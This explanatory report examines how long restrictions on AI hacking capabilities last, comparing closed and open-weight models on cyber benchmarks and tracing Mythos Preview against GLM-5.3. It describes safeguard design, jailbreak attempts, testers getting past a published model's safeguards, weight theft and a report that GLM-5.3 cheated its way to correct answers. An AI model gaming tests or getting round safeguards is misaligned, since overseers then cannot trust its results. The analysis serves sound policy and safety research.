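# How long restrictions on access to dangerous AI capabilities can last, and what they buy

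## What an access restriction is and how it can end

An access restriction on an AI model means that the developer lets only selected people use a capability, because someone could do serious harm with it. The American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access to the hacking abilities of their strongest models in 2026. Other developers are working towards the same abilities, so a restriction gains time, and anyone weighing its merits has to estimate how much.

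Whoever has a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users send requests to computers the developer controls and get answers back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and modify. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The most capable models at a given date, called the frontier, are closed, and The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) puts open-weight models a few months behind. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it.

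A developer can restrict only what passes through a service it controls. Its safeguards are all the measures meant to stop misuse, including refusal training (training the model to decline harmful requests), filters, monitoring and account bans. Under tiered access, the developer also gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the public.

### A request to a restricted model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one such arrangement. Fable and Mythos are the same model, with identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable to the public with extra safeguards, and Mythos, with some of those safeguards relaxed, to vetted people and organisations.

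Suppose a member of the public asks Fable to turn a known browser flaw into a working attack. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity as it processes text, screens all traffic and escalates anything that looks related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the escalated conversation, along with the probe's result, and decides whether to block it. If it does, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the reply on most interfaces. When Anthropic launched the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, it said it would tell users whenever this switch occurred and keep all traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. A security firm with cyber access to Mythos could send the same request and get the full answer.

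Anthropic's tests give some idea of how much the safeguards restrict the public version. With safeguards off, the model produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on flaws in an old version of Firefox, though the test left out some of the browser's defences. With safeguards on, the classifiers fired on every cyber evaluation Anthropic tried. Anthropic, which was assessing its own product, concludes that Fable gives a would-be attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does. It deliberately left a gap in the restriction by letting anyone use Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

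### Why it matters how long a restriction lasts

To show what could follow once a dangerous capability spreads, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that physicists had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. He generalises this into the hypothesis that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups before they act, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population,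 or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, but does not claim that it is true.

In his account, the danger depends on both how easy a technology is to use and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same people, in the same time, could release a germ that killed billions, civilisation probably would not last more than a few years.

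The number of users matters for the same reason. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. If the share were exactly one in a million, a group of 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including such a person, while a group of 100 million would include about a hundred. Vetting the smaller group should lower its chance further. The share of people willing to hack must be far larger, since the usual motive is money. The hacking capabilities that developers restricted in 2026 are not known to come anywhere near Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but the same arithmetic applies to smaller harms.

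Bostrom has little faith in secrecy, because others can make the same discovery even if a secret is well kept, and he regards censorship as a stopgap at best. He allows that a dangerous technology may at first require rare equipment and skill, and that a few years in which only a small group can use it may give societies time to put other protections in place. An access restriction is meant to lengthen that early period. The extra time is worth more when a protection can be built, as when software makers can fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Where no protection is possible, a delay only postpones the harm, though that is still worth something.

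### Three events that are easily confused

The exclusivity window is the period when only those a capability's developer admits can use it. People often treat the window as closed once a rival "catches up", a phrase that can refer to any of three events with very different consequences.

A rival may reach the capability and restrict it too. Anthropic gave its first model of this class, Mythos Preview, to a limited group of defenders in April 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company planned to limit its most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. Anthropic lost any commercial advantage it had from being the only company with the capability. The public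 still had no access to the withheld features, so the window for preventing misuse stayed open. But it became more fragile, because thieves could now target two sets of weights and either company could loosen its terms without consulting the other.

A developer may instead publish the weights. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor how people use the model, filter all their requests, ban them or withdraw the model. Refusal training stays in the published weights, but users can often undo it. A developer that runs a closed service can still withdraw a model. Anthropic, for example, suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored it.

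A malicious actor may still be unable to afford to use a model after it is published. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. AISI used the developers' advertised rates to price a long simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack cost roughly $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model also got less far into the network. These prices would deter hardly anyone from a single attempt, but the cost of a campaign of thousands of attempts could deter more people. A rich state may be able to afford to train an equivalent model itself long before anyone publishes one.

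### How a window ends

Four routes lead out of an exclusivity window.

| Route | Who gains the capability | What the original developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer builds an equally capable model independently and publishes its weights | Everyone who can afford to run it | Nothing to recall it |
| Another developer gets there sooner through distillation, then publishes | Everyone who can afford to run it, at an earlier date | Block or slow the copying beforehand; nothing afterwards |
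| Someone steals the weights | The thief and any chosen partners; everyone, if the thief publishes them | Tighten security for the next model |
| A user gets past the safeguards or misuses vetted access | That user, and others who learn the same trick | Close the gap and ban the account |

A capability becomes available to everyone when a developer publishes the weights of a model that has it. A developer that catches up but keeps its weights private is just one more party controlling access. An estimate of how long a restriction will last therefore depends as much on whether developers choose to publish as on how long they take to catch up. Companies and governments can change that choice at short notice, in either direction.

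Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, lets a follower develop its model sooner, but the follower still decides what to do with it. Anthropic built distillation detection into Fable 5, and flagged requests go to the weaker model, as do requests about hacking. The company says it worries that near-frontier abilities could be released elsewhere without adequate safeguards.

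Theft gives a capability to fewer actors than publication does, but those actors may be especially dangerous. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) names competitors, nation-states and major terrorist groups as the likely thieves. A state that steals a useful capability has strong reasons not to share or reveal it, so a theft may end the restriction for one very capable adversary while everyone else still believes it holds.

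People can misuse a model through the permitted channel from the first day. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran an outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours that found no universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across the board, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible and aims to make the remaining attacks slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. Such misuse breaches the restriction without ending it, provided that the developer notices.

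A restriction therefore has no single end date. It may have ended for a foreign intelligence service and partly ended for a criminal group with a working jailbreak, while it still holds for everyone else.

### Being ahead and being dangerous

Developers and governments often talk about keeping a lead, which is the distance between one developer's capabilities and another's. A danger threshold is a fixed level of capability at which some harm becomes feasible. A developer can therefore keep its lead even after its rivals cross a danger threshold.

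Pilz and colleagues explain why with a simple model, in which a developer that spends *i* dollars on computing power for training gets performance *p* = *f*(*i*). Better chips and better algorithms raise *f*(*i*) at every level of spending, year by year. This lowers the spending needed to reach a given performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also raises the performance that a given amount of spending buys, for every developer, including the biggest spender (the performance effect). The same improvement that lets a follower match last year's best model therefore lets the leader build a better one.

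Suppose the leader scores 100 on some scale and a follower scores 92, each gains one point a month, and the danger threshold is 110. The leader crosses the threshold in month 10, and the follower crosses it in month 18, when the leader has reached 118. If the follower then publishes, the restriction on whatever became possible at 110 will have lasted eight months, even if the leader stays eight points ahead forever.

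The model first assumes constant spending, equal access to improvements, and developers who can use only what they have trained themselves, then drops each assumption. Leaders have in fact raised their spending faster than others, which lengthens the window because the leader reaches the threshold earlier, not because the follower reaches it later. Keeping algorithmic advances secret delays the follower. Published or stolen weights bring the follower's date forward, because the recipient does not have to pay for training. If performance reaches a ceiling, as it did long ago in handwritten digit recognition, the lead itself shrinks away.

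Which of the two measures matters more depends on the kind of harm. In computer security, a lead still helps after attackers' models reach the threshold, because defenders with a stronger model may find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. In biology, the fixed threshold matters more because a lead may offer much less protection. Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very capable protein model might not readily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one.

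Developers also set different thresholds. OpenAI uses "Critical" for a model that, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its own two cyber tiers because it has not yet seen novel offensive capability from the model, but it still restricts access. An estimate of how long "dangerous hacking ability" will stay restricted is therefore of little use unless it specifies a level of ability, preferably one tied to a test that can be run on both closed and open-weight models.

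### The questions an estimator must answer

Each answer below feeds into the ones that follow.

1. What exactly is the capability, and at what measured level does it become dangerous?
2. Which actors is the restriction meant to keep out: individuals, criminal groups, or states?
3. How long will it take another developer to reach that level, given the present lag, the falling cost of training and whatever help distillation provides?
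4. Will any developer that reaches the level publish its weights, and how soon after getting there?
5. How likely is it that someone steals the weights, or gets regular use of the capability through the permitted channel, before that happens?
6. Once the weights are public, how long will it be before the actors in question can afford to run the model well enough to do the harm?
7. How much of the resulting window is preparation time, the part that defenders can use to reduce the harm, and what does the restriction cost legitimate users in the meantime?

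## Measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones

To measure the lag, an evaluator gives an open-weight model a test, notes its score and looks up when a closed model first did as well. Call the score *s*, the day the developer published the weights *t*(open), and the earliest release date of a closed model that scores *s* or more *t*(closed, *s*). Then:

*L*(*s*) = *t*(open) − *t*(closed, *s*)

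The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On short hacking tasks, AISI found it about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, a lag of 131 days (4.3 months). In a long simulated attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, a lag of 204 days (6.7 months). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, also assessed overall ability. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, a lag of 187 days (6.1 months). The measured lag for a single model can therefore vary by more than two months depending on the test.

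These figures give the lag on the day an open-weight model is published, when it is smallest. The lag then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, planned to publish the weights of its stronger Kimi K3 by 27 July. If nothing better than GLM-5.2 came out before then, the best downloadable model was 172 days behind on the short hacking tasks by that date.

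### General capability

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones on this index by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

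In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise for the year so far and found a lag of four months, or 8 index points. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Index scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted the open-weight model as level if that model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. This rule is generous to open-weight models, and the lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright.

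Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, was released on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so by these scores alone Kimi K2.6 was at least 153 days behind. But Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the scores of closed models released as late as March 2026. The eight-point gap also suggests that four months is a low estimate, because OpenAI took eight and a half months to improve by about that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

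The increase in Epoch's estimate from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because Epoch used a different averaging method the second time and four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval.

CAISI's overall figure for GLM-5.2, about six months, agrees with Epoch's stricter rule. CAISI used a method from educational testing called item response theory, which can compare models that have not all answered the same questions. It gives each model *i* an ability θ*ᵢ* and each question *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

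*pᵢⱼ* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models, then plotted each model's ability against its release date. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so that 50 per cent becomes about 91 per cent.

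*How far behind are open models?*, a study posted on an online forum in 2026, found a much longer lag on some tests. It covers 17 benchmarks and sets a series of threshold scores on each, usually 5 percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of about 4.3 months for each. From roughly 110 such crossings, the study estimates that open-weight models are 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose problems are not public. It also finds that the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

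Almost all the study's data come from Epoch's collection of benchmark results, so its agreement with Epoch on public benchmarks is not independent confirmation. The study's new information is the split between public and private benchmarks.

### Hacking ability

AISI ran two sorts of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technically minded person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner, and 8 an expert with at least ten years of experience. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model from five months earlier.

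The second test was a cyber range, a network built for attack practice, which simulated a company with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the leading models for cyber tasks even when it was new. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it tested, and other open-weight models can be further behind.

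AISI says the lag has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That earlier figure comes from internal tests that AISI has not published in detail, and the newer one is based on only two models. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a lag of 4 to 8 months for open-weight models generally, using other organisations' data. A narrowing in cyber is plausible, but a single strong release from Z.ai could account for much of it.

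CAISI's separate cyber scale also puts GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. Epoch has since published a longer estimate. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry reported that GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. As Epoch described it in June, the index drew on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build an exploit, the code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. AISI's narrow tasks cover a wider range of skills, many of them easier.

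### Why the estimates differ

Some benchmarks have become too easy to separate strong models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 92.9, each with a margin of error of about two points. Measured on that benchmark alone, the lag might appear to be zero. On ExploitBench, where models build exploits for known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the same two models scored 21.4 and 57.2. The gap in an average over many benchmarks therefore depends heavily on how many of them have become too easy.

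Contamination is a related problem. A public benchmark's questions can end up in training data, or a developer can tune a model to do well on that particular test. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make the measured lag shorter than the real one. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would put it no more than two months behind Anthropic. CAISI then tested the model on PortBench, its own unpublished benchmark, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language and pass hidden checks. GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6, so on this test it was more than 131 days behind. PortBench may simply require different skills from the public coding tests, and results from one benchmark aren't enough to tell whether that or contamination explains the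 difference. But the forum study found the same pattern across many benchmarks.

The forum study's estimate from private benchmarks, a lag of 8 to 10 months, may be somewhat high for three reasons that the study lists. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems, which could raise the scores of closed models. Evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions private, and faulty set-ups at those companies sometimes lower the models' scores. The first model to pass a threshold also tends to have had a lucky run, which favours closed models if evaluators test more of them. The study nevertheless suggests, with little data to go on, that the lag on real work is probably even longer, because large closed developers learn more from paying customers.

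Long tasks tend to produce longer lags than short ones. On AISI's range, a model that makes a bad plan at step 11 is never tested on step 20. AISI cannot say whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long task. It also treats the range as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. Tests by the evaluation company Vals show a similar pattern. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a restricted OpenAI model met about 81 per cent of the goals in two simulated break-ins and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73 per cent. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to go through one company's network to reach another's, they met 27 and 21 of the 31 goals. Converting either gap into months would require older closed models' scores on the same goals.

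Evaluators may also underestimate open-weight models, because drawing out a model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation, takes work on prompts, tools and computing budgets. AISI did no special elicitation and thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. An attacker who spends weeks adapting a downloaded model could do better than a government tester on a deadline, so the lag that matters for judging danger may be shorter than the measured one.

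Release dates introduce an error in the other direction. A closed developer has a model for some time before anyone outside can use it, and Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. The technical gap should be measured from when the capability first exists inside the company, a date outsiders rarely know. To judge an access restriction, it is better to measure from the day the developer admits its first outside users, because defenders cannot prepare before then. Both measurements should end when the weights are published, which can be later than the model's launch. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights up to eleven days later.

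Contamination could be the largest source of error, if the forum study is right that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost half. Errors from elicitation look smaller, at least in the few cases where someone has measured them.

### Gaps that no open-weight model has closed

Every estimate above measures the lag from an existing open-weight model back to the older closed model it equals. This leaves out closed capabilities that no open-weight model has reached yet, because their lag has no end date. Statisticians call these unfinished lags censored observations, and omitting them makes the typical lag look too short.

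Suppose closed models have reached five levels of ability. Open-weight models matched three of them after 4, 5 and 6 months, but have yet to match the other two after 8 and 9 months. The average lag for the three matched levels is 5 months. The average for all five must be at least 6.4 months, and that minimum rises for as long as either of the other two remains unmatched.

DeepSeek-R1 appeared about four months after o1-preview and caught up with it on several benchmarks. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that it did not catch up on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning programming problems, and that no open-weight model had done so eleven months after o1-preview appeared. Counting only completed catch-ups would therefore give a lag of four months on the other benchmarks and omit WeirdML.

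In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. AISI says that its estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. The estimate gives little basis for such a prediction because the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before the jumps.

A joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gives some idea of how far open-weight models still trailed in the summer. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder. The benchmark's hardest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 reached that level for none of the 41 flaws, and the strongest models reached it for 20 on average. On the 32-step range, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average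 and the strongest American models to step 28.5.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole range in one of ten attempts. Only a few closed models had completed it before, and the most reliable of them did so in six or seven attempts out of ten. An attacker who needs only one success and can keep trying therefore no longer had to wait for an open-weight model that could complete this range, but one who needs a dependable tool still did. The range has no defenders, and attacks on it set off no alarms, so neither result applies directly to a well-guarded company.

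If no open-weight model has yet matched a closed model's score, the time since the closed model's release is a lower bound on the lag. GPT-5.5 had been out for 84 days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and CAISI had scored GPT-5.5 at 40.7 per cent on ExploitBench, above Kimi K3's 32. On that day, one could conclude only that the lag behind GPT-5.5 on this benchmark would be more than 84 days. Anyone estimating the lag should keep such figures in the data, marked "at least", and revise them as new models appear.

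### Where to start an estimate

The ranges below are for the lag on the day an open-weight model is released. They are judgements based on the evidence above and do not account for any change in developers' willingness to publish.

| Domain | Starting range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, familiar kinds of test | 4 to 6 months | Epoch AI under its two matching rules; CAISI on GLM-5.2 |
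| General ability, unfamiliar problems | 8 to 10 months, perhaps slightly less | Private benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking, short tasks and known techniques | 4 to 7 months | AISI; CAISI; Barry |
| Hacking, long attacks and the hardest exploits | 7 months or more | AISI's range; the gaps that UK AISI / CAISI found |
| Biology | No measured range | None of the estimates covers it separately |

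The fourth row usually applies to a newly restricted hacking capability, because developers restrict the abilities that mark a jump. Ten months is a reasonable starting upper estimate, since AISI measured lags of that length in 2025, but open-weight models could take longer to match a large enough jump.

The old average of three months is also a poor guide because part of it dates from a time when Meta, an American company, was publishing weights close to the frontier. Chinese developers now lead among open-weight models, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models, open and closed together, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Other abilities need their own measurements. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

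Biology has far less public measurement than cyber. CAISI put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2, but recorded only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. The model answered more of them than American models did, but that is evidence about its safeguards rather than its ability. General science benchmarks include some biology, but mostly as exam questions, which are weak evidence of whether a model could help somebody through laboratory work. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. Until an evaluator gives open and closed models the same biology tests and publishes the dates, anyone estimating how long a biological capability will stay restricted has to use the general range of 4 to 10 months as a guess.

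## A restricted capability and its open-weight successor in 2026

Judging a restriction requires knowing how long it kept a dangerous capability under controlled access before anyone could download a comparable model. The best-documented case so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026. By the end of August, Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that comes close to Mythos Preview on some tests of hacking ability but falls short on at least one other.

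### From April to August

According to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026), Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. It withheld the model from commercial release but gave trusted defenders access through a new programme, Project Glasswing.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because it could build exploits, an ability Epoch AI distinguishes from finding flaws. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Anthropic reports that in several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits only twice. Mythos Preview could build the parts of an attack and combine them into a complete one. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic post from 22 May, predicted that models this capable would become widely available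 in 6 to 12 months.

In June, the security firm 360 made the first Chinese claim to have caught up, saying that its system for finding flaws was equivalent to Mythos. Nobody had independently verified this, according to The Standard. The system combined AI models with security data and automated tools, so it was not a downloadable model of the same kind.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Selected partners would get access first, and only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights before. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports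 that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

Z.ai's voluntary delay would have ended on 28 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, confirms that Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, also dates the release to August. From 7 April to 28 August is 143 days, or 4.7 months. It would be 146 days if the release slipped to 31 August. The voluntary delay accounts for 14 of the 143 days.

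If GLM-5.3 counts as matching Mythos Preview's level, it arrived about 14 weeks after Anthropic's May forecast, roughly half the shortest time Anthropic had expected. Anthropic's testers used simple methods to get past the published model's safeguards in most attempts.

### Where GLM-5.3 came level

Anthropic published its own comparison a month after the release, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai's scores appear in its model card, *GLM-5.3*. The security research firm Irregular ran a third set of tests, described in The Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

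| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model | Source of the GLM-5.3 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's binary exploitation test | 4% of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview: 6% | Anthropic |
| ExploitBench, average progress | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Z.ai |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | 105 of 869 tasks | Mythos Preview: 157 of 898; Mythos 5: 181 | Z.ai |
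| CyberGym | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Z.ai |
| Irregular's attack scenarios | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different test | Irregular |

For each of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, the model gets a vulnerable copy of Chrome's JavaScript engine, the patch that fixes the flaw and up to 300 turns to build an exploit. A program checks for 16 abilities, arranged in five tiers. To reach the top tier, arbitrary code execution, the model must break out of a sandbox, a barrier that stops attackers from using a flaw in the engine to get deeper into the browser. In the tests that Cheng and colleagues described in May, only Mythos Preview could do so reliably.

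The success rates in Anthropic's comparison were 12.2 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 13.7 per cent for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 4.6 percentage points between two equally good models, so a gap of 1.5 points cannot show which one is better. The totals also don't show how many different flaws each model exploited, and a model that succeeded on only a few would be less useful to an attacker, even with the same total. Assuming ten attempts at each flaw, 50 successes could come from as few as five flaws. In the earlier tests, Mythos Preview had produced a full exploit at least once for 21 of the 41 flaws.

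Anthropic's binary exploitation test counts how often a model takes control of which instructions a program runs next. Four successes against six are too few to rank the two models. The comparison with older and rival models is more informative. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did not succeed on any of the tasks, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* also reports zero for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Luck could explain the difference between four successes and any one of those zeros, but it is unlikely to explain the difference from all four. Z.ai is also unlikely to have tuned its model to the test, because the test is internal to Anthropic.

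Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 supports the idea that the model is close to Mythos Preview. Z.ai reports 54.4 per cent, less than three points below the 57.2 per cent that CAISI had earlier measured for Mythos Preview. For Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, Z.ai's scores are within about three points of government testers' scores. The ExploitBench scores cannot be compared with the 50 in 410, because they give credit for partial progress and pool three runs at each flaw.

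### What it did not match

By August, Mythos Preview was no longer Anthropic's best model. Mythos 5 had followed in June and scored 78.0 per cent on ExploitBench, far above GLM-5.3. The model card lists that score under Fable 5, the public version, while The Standard attributes it to Mythos 5. The score more likely comes from Mythos 5, because Fable 5 hands requests about hacking to a weaker model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5 per cent. Z.ai had therefore come close to the capability that Anthropic first restricted in April, but Anthropic's restricted model in August was still well ahead.

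GLM-5.3 trailed even Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which the model has to use known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the Linux kernel and a range of open-source projects to break in and retrieve a secret from the target. In two hours, Mythos Preview solved 17.5 per cent of the tasks and GLM-5.3 solved 12.1 per cent. With six hours, GLM-5.3 reached 15 per cent. The test conditions differed slightly. Z.ai used 869 of the tasks, while the ExploitGym paper used 898, and Z.ai adjusted the time limit for each model's speed. Neither difference seems large enough to explain why GLM-5.3 scored nearly a third lower. ExploitGym covers much more software than ExploitBench, so it is probably the better guide to general skill at exploiting flaws.

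GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, but the test no longer separates strong models well. The Chinese security company NSFOCUS says that running GLM-5.3 inside the company's own system raised the model's score to 95.02 per cent, and that the older GLM-5.2 scored 93.63 per cent in the same system. If so, the surrounding tools made more difference than the newer model. Success on the test is also weak evidence that a model can find new flaws. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), CyberGym's creators checked 759 program crashes by hand and confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws.

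Irregular tested longer attacks, arguing in *CyScenarioBench* that isolated tasks miss the uncertainty of a real attack, where each step depends on earlier ones. Its scenarios draw on real incidents and require a model to choose a route, coordinate several steps and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of the thirteen scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. Besides GPT-6 Astra's nine out of ten, Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that closed models completed twelve out of twelve in another evaluation.

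GPT-6 Astra came out in September, after GLM-5.3, so the comparison is better evidence of how far the frontier had moved than of whether Z.ai had matched Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so open-weight models may lag closed ones by as much as eight months on this sort of attack.

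CAISI combined its cyber benchmarks and estimated on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American frontier. Kumari points out that the American models compared included some available only to vetted users. CAISI had found about the same lag for GLM-5.2, released ten weeks earlier, so by its measure Z.ai had kept pace with the frontier. Barry's estimate for GLM-5.3 is longer, at six to seven months, perhaps because Epoch's index gives more weight to building exploits. Counting back from late August, that estimate would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models released before Mythos Preview.

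### Memory and real attacks

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws deliberately inserted into open-source code. Code the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs the researchers examined, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes only as support for a conclusion the model had already reached. A model that has memorised the original program can detect what has changed without working out why the new code is dangerous. This shortcut would not help with a flaw present from the start, because there would be no clean version to memorise.

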